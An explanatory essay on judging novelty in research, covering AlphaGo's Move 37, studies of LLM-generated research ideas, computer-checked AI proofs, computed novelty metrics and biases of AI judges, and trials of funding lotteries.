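A game of Go ends within hours, so experts who react to a strange move soon find out who won. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, the predecessor to AlphaZero, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game is probably the most famous case of a machine's output startling experts.

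### Move 37

AlphaGo's move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to avoid this so early in a game because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating live in English, called the move very strange. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months earlier. He found the move odd at first and then beautiful. Lee Sedol took about 15 minutes to reply and eventually resigned.

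David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, told *Wired* that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. That number measures how unusual the move was. AlphaGo estimated the move's strength separately, by searching ahead and evaluating who would be winning. Professionals came to see the move as creative and strong, and became more willing to play similar shoulder hits. Lee said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

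The commentators' first reaction was more surprise than considered judgment. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove them wrong, since a program that won four of the five games would probably have won this one with an ordinary move.

In game four, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one-in-10,000 chance of being played. The program replied badly and then made several odd moves that really were mistakes, and Lee won. A commentator who had concluded from game two that AlphaGo's odd moves were brilliant would have been wrong about these.

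### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

A research idea takes much longer to test than a move in Go, so Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, began by collecting people's first impressions. They asked 49 researchers who study how computers process language to write one idea each, and compared these with ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model (LLM) that is now long out of date. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a model's instructions to get better answers.

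For each of seven topics, the agent wrote 4,000 rough ideas, only about 200 of which were not duplicates, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The study used 49 of the agent's top-ranked ideas and 49 that one of the researchers picked by hand from its output. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small check, experts correctly told the AI ideas from the human ones half the time, no better than guessing.

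In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, the AI ideas picked by the agent 5.64 and the AI ideas picked by hand 5.81. The overall scores were closer, at 4.68, 4.85 and 5.34. These overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility, so the reviewers showed little of the fixation on feasibility that some grant panels have. But the novelty scores came from the same reviewers, who may have called some ideas novel because they liked them.

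The human ideas were not the writers' best. Most of the writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had other researchers carry out 43 of the ideas. The researchers chose a topic but received a random idea within it, so an idea's earlier score did not determine whether anyone tried it. This largely avoids the missing outcomes that make rejected loans and unaired television pilots hard to study. Another 23 people dropped out, only one because of the idea, which was too vague. Each project took 103 hours on average and ended in a short paper. Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

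| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, chance could explain those differences.

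The drop is probably exaggerated. The 24 AI ideas had scored higher beforehand than the agent's ideas in general, for example 6.00 against about 5.5 for expected effectiveness. Some of that lead was probably luck, because the first reviewers agreed so little. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half put in the top and bottom quarters, the agreement was 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Lucky scores tend to fall on a second review, regardless of the experimental results. Measured from the averages for all the original ideas, the AI ideas lose about 1.1 points more than the human ideas on effectiveness, rather than 1.8. On novelty, the difference stays at about one point.

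The drop in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment doesn't change how original an idea is. Similar papers may have appeared in the meantime, but that should have lowered the scores of human ideas too. Across projects, changes in the novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in the overall score, so reviewers may have found a method less original once they knew it didn't work well. Or the finished paper may have shown that an impressive-sounding method was a small change to an old one.

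Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the ideas would work. One thought an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The AI ideas also included steps that were hard to carry out. Six required human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, and another relied on a dataset that does not exist. Excluding the six ideas that required human evaluation did not change the conclusion.

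The first scores also barely predicted how individual ideas would score later. The correlation between the first and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, though samples this small could hide a moderate relationship.

Reviewers gave the highest scores to ideas that looked new and then had to lower those scores, which counts against a general penalty for novelty. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) places the fault in both the ideas and the judges. However, the ideas were not very strange. A title like "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting" combines terms that every reviewer already knew, so the idea sounds original but is easy to understand. The most novel proposals at the medical school may have been harder to understand. People may well overrate new combinations of familiar terms and underrate less familiar ideas, but no study has had the same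 judges assess both.

### Is it correct?

Mathematicians can now leave much of the checking of a proof to a computer by writing it in a language such as Lean, in which a program verifies every step. Nobody then has to trust a first impression of an unfamiliar argument. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of experts a proof of this kind that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

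The committee's five physicists and mathematicians withheld the proof from publication while they checked it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Early in November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

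A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Suppose someone announces a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The computer will accept a one-line proof, because any even number $n$ is $1 + (n-1)$. Only a person who reads the definition will notice the mistake. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof OpenAI published about the equations of fluid flow also covered less than its announcement.

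Reading definitions is slow, and there are many of them. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, which describes putting into Lean a famous theorem that connects an enormous symmetry group with number theory, Guu (2026) warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, makes a similar point about 722 papers that OpenAI released together. About 45% came with Lean code, but in many cases nobody has yet systematically tested what the code establishes. The checks still seem to help, since the three papers that OpenAI has retracted because of a sign error were all among the roughly 400 without Lean code.

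When no computer can check an answer, experts can misjudge its correctness even on familiar material. The physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems to test AI models. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of them. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives the final count as 49 and reports that the model also found subtle errors in several of the human answers. A grader who trusted those answers would have marked correct work wrong, even with no bias against novelty.

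### Is it new?

A proof checker cannot determine whether someone else had already proved a result. The Yang–Mills proof passed every test of correctness, but Douglas and colleagues found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses, part of a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, Anthropic's model, and he called the new result "essentially the same finding" as theirs, but did not accuse the company of deliberate copying (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’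 CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

Both sides could be telling the truth. If the agents never had access to the Copenhagen work, the finding was new to them even though others had made it earlier. A search of published papers would have supported Anthropic's claim, because the earlier work was unpublished. Settling the question would require records of who knew what and when, and even then people could disagree about how much credit each side deserves.

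Computers can still help by searching the published record, which they do far faster than a reviewer can. In 80 of the 298 reviews of prompting ideas, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to show that an idea was not new. But a search returns similar papers, and somebody has to decide whether the idea differs from them in an important way. AI reviewers may be poorly suited to that. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews overemphasized technical validity and gave novelty less attention than expert reviews did.

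### Does it matter?

A result can be correct and new and still change very little. According to the Chinese article, physicists see the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof as confirming something they already assumed. That may be a fair judgment from a physicist whose calculations will come out the same as before, but a mathematician who wanted the theory made rigorous has good reason to value the proof more.

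The importance of Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published in November 2026, is similarly split between present and future. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers use hard problems about them to build encryption that should resist quantum computers. According to The Record, a computer had checked the proofs in Lean. One result is a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, a type also used in US encryption standards.

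In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers assessed a new attack on lattice cryptography. Against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best older ones, which are already far from practical. It matters because the computation it needs grows slowly as the lattices get larger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an old attack on a lattice of size $n$ takes $2^{0.3n}$ steps and a new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$. At $n = 512$, the old attack needs about $2^{154}$ steps and the new one $2^{729}$, so the new one offers no advantage. At $n = 8{,}192$, the new attack needs fewer steps, $2^{2197}$ compared with about $2^{2458}$ for the old one.

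Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. That is a reasonable summary for someone encrypting data today, but the panel also expects researchers to improve the attack soon and can't say whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. A computer can calculate the computing resources the attack needs now, but predicting what it will lead to is much like forecasting the impact of a grant proposal, and the panel sensibly avoided giving it a single score. It recommended continuing the move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

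Experts seem willing to accept that an AI result is important once they know it is right. When an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, mathematicians called its method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The magazine adds that a leading journal would probably have published the proof if people had found it without AI. OpenAI released the experts' comments with its announcement, so they are not a random sample. Still, the praise fits the pattern that novelty is received better in finished papers than in proposals.

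The Chinese article also mentions researchers who say they have used GPT-6 Astra to work out a new approach to quantum gravity. Neither an experiment nor a proof checker can currently test it, so physicists have to decide whether it deserves years of their time before they know whether it is correct, and if they ignore it, they may never find out.

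## Computed measures of novelty as a substitute for human judges

A computer can calculate how unusual a new approach to quantum gravity looks compared with earlier work, but it can't yet determine whether the approach deserves years of physicists' time. Such novelty scores are easy to compute and don't depend on whether anybody likes the result. Several of the studies of grants and journals used them to decide which work was novel, so a flaw in the measures would also affect their findings.

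### Unusual references

Uzzi (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured a paper's novelty from its reference list. Any two journals that a paper cites form a pair, and a rare pair suggests that the paper combines ideas people usually keep apart. Uzzi counted how often each pair occurred in a given year, then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. The pair's score is

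$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{average count after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled counts}}.$$

Uzzi scored pairs of journals by how common the combination was. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored +21.55 with *Experientia*, a common pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one. Uzzi used the median score of a paper's pairs to measure how conventional it was, and the 10th percentile to capture its most unusual combinations. About 41% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a 10th percentile below zero, which counted as novel. *The geography of novel and atypical research* repeated the calculation on almost 38 million papers from another database and found nearly the same mix of novel and conventional work.

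The measure is therefore reproducible, but it gives odd results for obscure journals. Suppose that shuffling produces a certain pair 0.04 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If one paper then cites both journals together for the first time, the pair's score is (1 − 0.04)/0.2 = 4.8, which counts as conventional. A pair can score below zero only if chance would have produced it more than once on average. The measure can therefore detect large journals that seldom appear together, but it misses new combinations of small ones.

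Wang and colleagues, who found that novel papers get their credit late, counted only first-time pairs. Their formula adds up how difficult each new pair was to make:

$$\text{novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs}} (1 - \cos\theta_{ij}).$$

The cosine measures how similar the two journals are in which other journals they are cited with. In their illustration, papers have cited journal 1 three times with journal 3 and five times with journal 5. They have cited journal 2 six times with journal 3, twice with journal 4 and three times with journal 5. If there were no other journals, the cosine would be $33/(\sqrt{34} \times 7) \approx 0.81$, so a first pairing of journals 1 and 2 would add only 0.19. A first pairing of two journals that had never been cited with the same third journal would add 1.

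Denk and Horstmann's paper on slicing brain tissue inside a microscope scored 5.79, in the top 1% of its field. It cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and all nine included *Nature Materials*. If the paper had not cited that journal, it would have scored zero, even though its method would have been just as new.

An author could also raise the score with an irrelevant citation. Wang and colleagues guard against this by ignoring the less cited half of journals and by counting a new pair only if a later paper repeats it within three years. The score therefore depends partly on what other scientists do later, so a combination that everyone ignores gets no credit, and nobody can calculate the final score when a manuscript is submitted.

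### Unusual words

Stories and chatbot answers have no reference lists, so researchers look at the words. An n-gram is a run of *n* words, and a text has high n-gram novelty if its runs of words are rare in some huge collection of text. Saakyan and colleagues used collections of 2.6 trillion and 4.2 trillion tokens. For each word, their software finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the collection, and calculates how often the word came next:

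$$P(\text{word}) = \frac{\text{count of the run followed by the word}}{\text{count of the run}}.$$

The score for an expression of $N$ words is its perplexity, $(P_1 \times P_2 \times \cdots \times P_N)^{-1/N}$. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have a perplexity of 10, the same as if each word had been chosen from ten equally likely words.

Professional writers then judged the expressions. An expression counted as creative only if it seemed novel, made sense by itself and fitted its passage. Each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that an expression was judged creative (odds ratio 1.96), yet the writers judged only about 9% of the expressions in the most n-gram-novel quarter creative. That low share is weaker evidence against the measure than it appears, because the writers called only 7% of the expressions highlighted for them novel at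 all, so most of any group would have failed.

The measure also misses good writing that uses plain words. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its foreshadowing and vivid metaphor.

Instead of counting runs of words, researchers can ask how well a language model predicts a text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, use the average surprise per token,

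$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it. This is the average log-likelihood from the typicality-bias formula with the sign reversed. Stories by the two base models in the study scored about 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven per token.

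This measure can overstate the novelty of short texts. The start of a text is hard for a model to predict, so the first few tokens always score high, and a short text has few others to bring the average down. One of the generated stories consisted of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats, equivalent to a probability of about one in 500 per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed this by giving the model the writing prompt first and scoring only the story.

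They had less success with incoherence. They wanted pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, and tried three ways to get them from Zephyr, a small open chatbot. Asking for a story with a probability under 10% did not make the stories less predictable, so users may not get strange answers from a small model this way. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more frequent, made the stories 0.77 nats less predictable, but one of them contradicts itself. A map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how the river can be missing from the map. Choosing the least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories produced a smaller difference in predictability and more incoherent plots.

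The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The researchers found the more predictable story more creative in six of the eight pairs. The sample is tiny, and half the pairs were chosen to be extreme, but the result suggests that someone who marks down improbable text may be objecting to a plot that makes no sense. A page of random letters would probably score higher than any of these stories on both computed measures of novelty.

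### Distance from earlier work

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, an old idea at (1, 0) and a new one at (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2.

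Embeddings can miss a small change that reverses the meaning. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) prepared 8,225 pairs of scene descriptions that differed in the main subject and in one other detail, such as whether a bird was in front of a tree stump or behind it. A language model classified 96.5% of the pairs as contradictory, but their average cosine similarity was 0.80, hardly lower than the 0.85 between the descriptions and the neutral prompts they were based on. A proposal that overturns a theory in the field's usual vocabulary could therefore look like a near-copy of older work, and a dull idea in strange jargon could look new.

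Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used distance to steer a search. Their method, novelty search, breeds computer programs and gives each one the score

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are its nearest neighbours among current programs and an archive of earlier novel ones. If $k$ is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 7, the score is 4. The programs with the highest scores reproduce. Because the novel ones enter the archive, repeating an old trick earns little.

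One experiment tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded robots for finishing near the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection solved it in 4. Novelty search, which ignored the goal, solved it in 39. Robots had to explore places that looked worse before they could reach the goal, so a judge who scored them by apparent progress would have discarded the ones worth building on.

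In the maze, novelty search had two advantages that it would lack elsewhere. The walls limited where a robot could end up, and Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots only by their final positions. Two robots stuck in the same corner counted as identical, however they got there. For a walking robot, novelty search rewards falling over in a new way. Lehman and Stanley expect the robot to run out of new ways to fall and start walking, but a language model can produce new nonsense indefinitely.

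### No term for value

None of these formulas has a term for value. They could supply the originality score in Kim and Runco's definition of creativity, but somebody would still have to score the utility.

The scores also depend on a record that people made, so past rejections can affect them. If journals had turned down a certain kind of study for 30 years, the record would contain few examples, and the next one would look newer than it was. Databases also leave things out. The replication of Uzzi's measure ignored 10% of references because they were not to journal articles, so a combination familiar from books or conference papers could look unprecedented. Surprise scores from a language model likewise depend on what people wrote and what developers collected for training.

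### AI models as judges

An AI model can at least try to assess value. Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick out the novel expressions in a passage and compared its choices with the writers'. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed expressions and false alarms, was 41 out of 100, against about 10 for random picks. GPT-5 did much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, which is the skill needed to tell creativity from noise. It scored 13.5 on that task, against about 2 for random picks.

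GPT-5's novelty scores also predicted which of two passages people preferred. The odds ratio was 1.88 for three expert writers and 1.24 for ordinary users, though the latter result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). If the choice were otherwise even, the experts would prefer the higher-scoring passage 65% of the time and ordinary users 55% of the time. A measure based on n-grams had an odds ratio of 1.66 for the experts, and chance could explain the difference from GPT-5's.

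The experts compared human imitations of famous authors with AI imitations, while the crowd compared two AI texts, so the results don't show that experts like novelty more than the crowd does. If the experts preferred the human versions for any reason, and those versions also contained more novel expressions, GPT-5's scores would have predicted their choices anyway.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes AI judges prefer predictable text. They took two small open models, Zephyr and OLMo-2, at each stage from base model to finished chatbot, and had every version write stories and judge stories by the other family. Training made the writing more predictable, lowering the surprise per token, as measured by the other family's base model, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and about 24% for Zephyr's.

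Training hardly changed the judges' preferences. When asked which story was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point, although the data can't rule out a rise of up to about 5 points when two stories differed greatly in predictability. However, a judge may have the preference from the start, and the OLMo-2 base model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which finished AI judges rated easily predicted text higher than people did.

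They found a more serious fault through a basic check, in which each judge compared a story with the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge chose the real story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, finished | 48% | 98% |
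| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO (finished) | 40% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, as if "creative" meant only "unusual". A developer who used it to reward creativity would get incoherent text. Larger models than these may well do better, but the check takes little effort and is worth running for anyone who uses an AI judge of creative work.

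Image metrics, by contrast, have shown a strong tendency to score typical-looking images above correct ones, which Roy and colleagues call prototypicality bias. One of their prompts describes a pondside scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. A metric passes if it scores the cockroach image higher.

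On 900 such pairs, the majority of human judges chose the correct image 82 to 91% of the time, depending on the subject. CLIPScore, which compares embeddings of the image and the text, was right 25 to 32% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. PickScore, a metric trained on human preferences, managed 31 to 34%. Since CLIPScore did just as badly without such training, human raters can't be the only source of the bias. GPT-5 was right 51 to 56% of the time. (Ties counted as failures, so part of GPT-5's low score may come from giving both images the same mark.)

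The story and image results are compatible because Roy and colleagues measured how strong a preference was in finished metrics, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much it grew during training. The image prompts also used vague words like "animal", which may fit a cat better than a cockroach. An AI judge's preference for novelty seems to depend on the medium, the model and the adjective in the question, so a developer has to test each judge on the task it will do.

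### A language model's sense of what is interesting

An open-ended system needs a way to choose its next task, and most possible tasks are pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. The robot is always learning something, so a rule that rewards learning would let it continue forever. Hand-written novelty formulas don't solve this, because a system can satisfy them with endless trivial variations. OMNI instead uses a language model to predict which tasks people would typically find interesting, and makes the boring ones a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

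In a simple game resembling Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the program. The program learned 14 of the interesting tasks with OMNI, 9 when it chose tasks only by how fast it was improving, and 3 when it chose at random.

OMNI inherits human taste by design, since its developers argue that language models learn what people find interesting from what people write. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise repetition, which is useful because repetitive tasks overwhelm these systems. It doesn't show whether the model would recognise a valuable task that most people would dismiss, because the researchers decided in advance which tasks were boring and none of those tasks was valuable.

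In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) have a language model invent tasks for a robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and write the code for them. The model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. In one run it discarded only one task out of 23, perhaps because a language model had also proposed them. The system produced a wider range of tasks, as measured with embeddings, than versions without the archive or the request for interesting tasks, but each was run only three times. Faldor and colleagues also report a steady rise in the number of interesting tasks learned, but a language model again judges which tasks are interesting, so that result is partly circular.

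They think the model's judgement might extend beyond anything in human data as the archive grows, but leave the question open. Researchers could test this with a language model trained only on text from before some date. They would show it ideas that experts dismissed soon after that date and check whether it ranked the ones that later succeeded above the ones that failed.

### Where the scores help

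Computed measures of novelty are most useful when a person makes the final decision. Software can remove near-duplicates from a large pool, as Si and colleagues' agent did with its rough research ideas. It can also show a reviewer the closest earlier work, which is often more helpful than a novelty score.

A funder could use the scores to choose which rejected proposals to reconsider, for example those with high computed novelty whose reviewers disagreed. If proposals behaved like the expressions in Saakyan and colleagues' study, someone would have to read about 11 flagged proposals to find one creative one. Reading that many grant proposals takes weeks, rather than the minute it takes to read 11 phrases, so a quick check for coherence should come first. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged proposals to learn what the score misses.

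Funders should not use the score in the funding decision itself. Applicants would soon learn which references raise it, and they could easily add citations to unrelated journals.

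## Trials of funding lotteries and reserved high-risk money

A funder that suspects its panels of favouring familiar work can give them less say. It can make the final selection by lottery, or reserve money for risky work and award it under different rules. Funders have tried both, but few have checked whether the money went to more novel projects.

### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and chance decides among some or all of the rest. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, began doing this in 2017 in Experiment!, a programme that offered up to €120,000 for unusual ideas in science and engineering. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, describes the steps:

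1. Staff picked 80 to 120 anonymous applications that fitted the programme.
2. Two members of an outside jury assessed each one.
3. The jury met and chose the best 15 to 20 for funding.
4. Every application that the jury considered fundable, including its own favourites, went into a lottery drum.
5. Under the eye of the foundation's legal adviser, staff drew the same number again.

One argument for funding lotteries is that reviewers can usually spot a bad proposal but can't reliably rank the decent ones. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 2,705 Australian applications, 620 of which won grants. Of those winners, 59% would have lost with some other sets of reviewers. If the ranking of middling proposals is mostly noise, choosing among them by lottery loses little and spares the panel some debate.

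The other argument for a lottery is that once two proposals are in the draw, the strange one is as likely to be picked as the ordinary one. Ulrike Bischler, who ran Experiment!, adds that inexperienced jurors may defer to senior ones in a discussion, which can't happen in a draw.

### What the screen has already removed

A funding lottery gives equal chances only to the proposals that enter it. Suppose a funder receives 900 familiar proposals and 100 novel ones, all equally good, and its initial screen passes 40% of the familiar ones but only 20% of the novel ones. Then 360 familiar proposals and 20 novel ones enter the lottery. If the funder draws 95 winners, about 90 will be familiar and 5 novel. Overall, a familiar proposal has a 10% chance of being funded and a novel one has a 5% chance, the same two-to-one disadvantage that the screen created.

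The effect of a lottery therefore depends heavily on the cutoff for entering it. In the earlier example of calibrated reviewers, a cutoff of 65 let through 4.7% of the familiar proposals and 0.3% of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose the funder receives equal numbers of both and instead draws the same number of winners at random from all proposals scoring above 40. It will fund about 2.4% of the familiar proposals and 2.6% of the unfamiliar ones, but the winners' average true quality will fall from about 69 to 51 because the draw ignores differences between scores above 40.

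### Four programmes

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was one of the first funders to use a lottery. Reviewers of its Explorer Grants, a scheme for unconventional health research, decide which applications are good enough, and a ballot picks the winners. Applicants favoured this by about two to one, according to Wang. But the council awarded only three to eleven grants a year by lottery in the period the Volkswagen Foundation describes, far too few to reveal a modest change in the kind of research that won funding.

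Experiment! was larger, with 183 grants and more than 5,000 applications between 2013 and 2021. Women submitted one in six of the winning proposals before the lottery and one in four afterwards, in line with their share of applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a meeting report from a campaign to reform research assessment, adds that more early-career researchers and more small subjects won funding. The result for small subjects is the closest of these to evidence about novelty, since a jury may have nobody who knows a small field well, though a project in such a field can still be routine.

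The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly. According to *Funding by lottery*, it draws lots to break ties at the funding threshold. A statistical model can identify which proposals are too close to call. If a funder can afford 50 grants, and 40 proposals are clearly above the threshold while another 20 are too close to separate, it funds the 40 and draws 10 of the 20. This keeps most of the information from the reviewers' assessments, so it doesn't help a novel proposal that they placed well below the threshold.

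The British Academy has gone much further with its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. Since 2022, its Fellows have only checked whether applications meet a quality threshold, and the Academy has picked the winners at random from those that do. About 60% pass, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so if the usual share passed, each applicant in the draw had about a one-in-three chance of an award.

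Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage won 11% of awards before the British Academy introduced partial randomisation and 17% afterwards. Their share of applications rose just as much, from 13% to 19%, so the increase in awards seems to come from who applied rather than from fairer treatment of applicants. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the randomised scheme with Academy fellowships and found that the lottery attracted about 500 more applicants a year. They hope that a wider pool will bring more diverse ideas, but they did not measure whether it did. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

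### The evaluation that measured novelty

None of these four programmes has reported how novel its funded projects were, though the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme has come close. It offers up to €175,000 for two years of radical, early-stage research, and between 2020 and 2025 it funded 107 of 1,135 applications. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous proposal, and an international jury reads the best ones. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and calls others "worthy of funding". The board then picks about the same number of winners from the second group by drawing sealed letters.

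*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) measured the novelty of applicants' earlier papers, not of their proposals. Among applications that people decided without a draw, applicants whose papers cited a mix of fields one standard deviation wider were 2 percentage points less likely to be funded. That is a noticeable loss when fewer than one applicant in ten succeeds. Although the reviewers did not see names and were looking for radical ideas, the screen still seems to have excluded some of the more unusual applicants.

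Among applicants in the draw, the same difference raised the chance of winning by 10.5 points. A fair draw gives every entrant the same chance whatever they have published, so the 10.5 points must come from luck or from the way the evaluators grouped the applications. The draw can stop reviewers from marking down novelty at the last step, but it can't reward novelty. It therefore can't shift funding towards exploratory research, as Vingre and colleagues conclude the lottery does, though they warn that few applications reached the draw.

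Vingre and colleagues also compared what funded and unfunded applicants published afterwards. The funded applicants' papers cited a slightly wider mix of fields, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but their texts differed no more in meaning from earlier work, and the papers were no more disruptive. The comparison is between winning and losing a grant, so it doesn't show whether the draw chose better than a jury would have.

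Citations varied more among funded applicants to the 1000 Ideas programme than among winners of the fund's ordinary grants, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.5. The evaluators take this as a sign that the programme supports riskier work. But the gap in variation was almost as large among unfunded applicants (also 3.0 and 2.5), though it was not statistically significant, so the programme may simply attract people whose results vary more.

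### Money reserved for risky work

Stephan and Franzoni (2023) write that funders can support more risky research by creating separate awards for it or by making ordinary peer review less averse to risk, and that the NIH has mostly done the first. It has four such awards, partly divided by career stage: the Pioneer, New Innovator, Transformative Research and Early Independence awards. Separate awards let reviewers apply different standards without debating them for every application for an R01, the NIH's standard research grant. But they don't change the R01 panels, which allocate far more money.

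The best evidence that funding terms can change research comes from a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists rather than specific projects. It supports them for years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are typically shorter and tied to a proposed project. The researchers compared Howard Hughes investigators, before and after their appointment, with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes.

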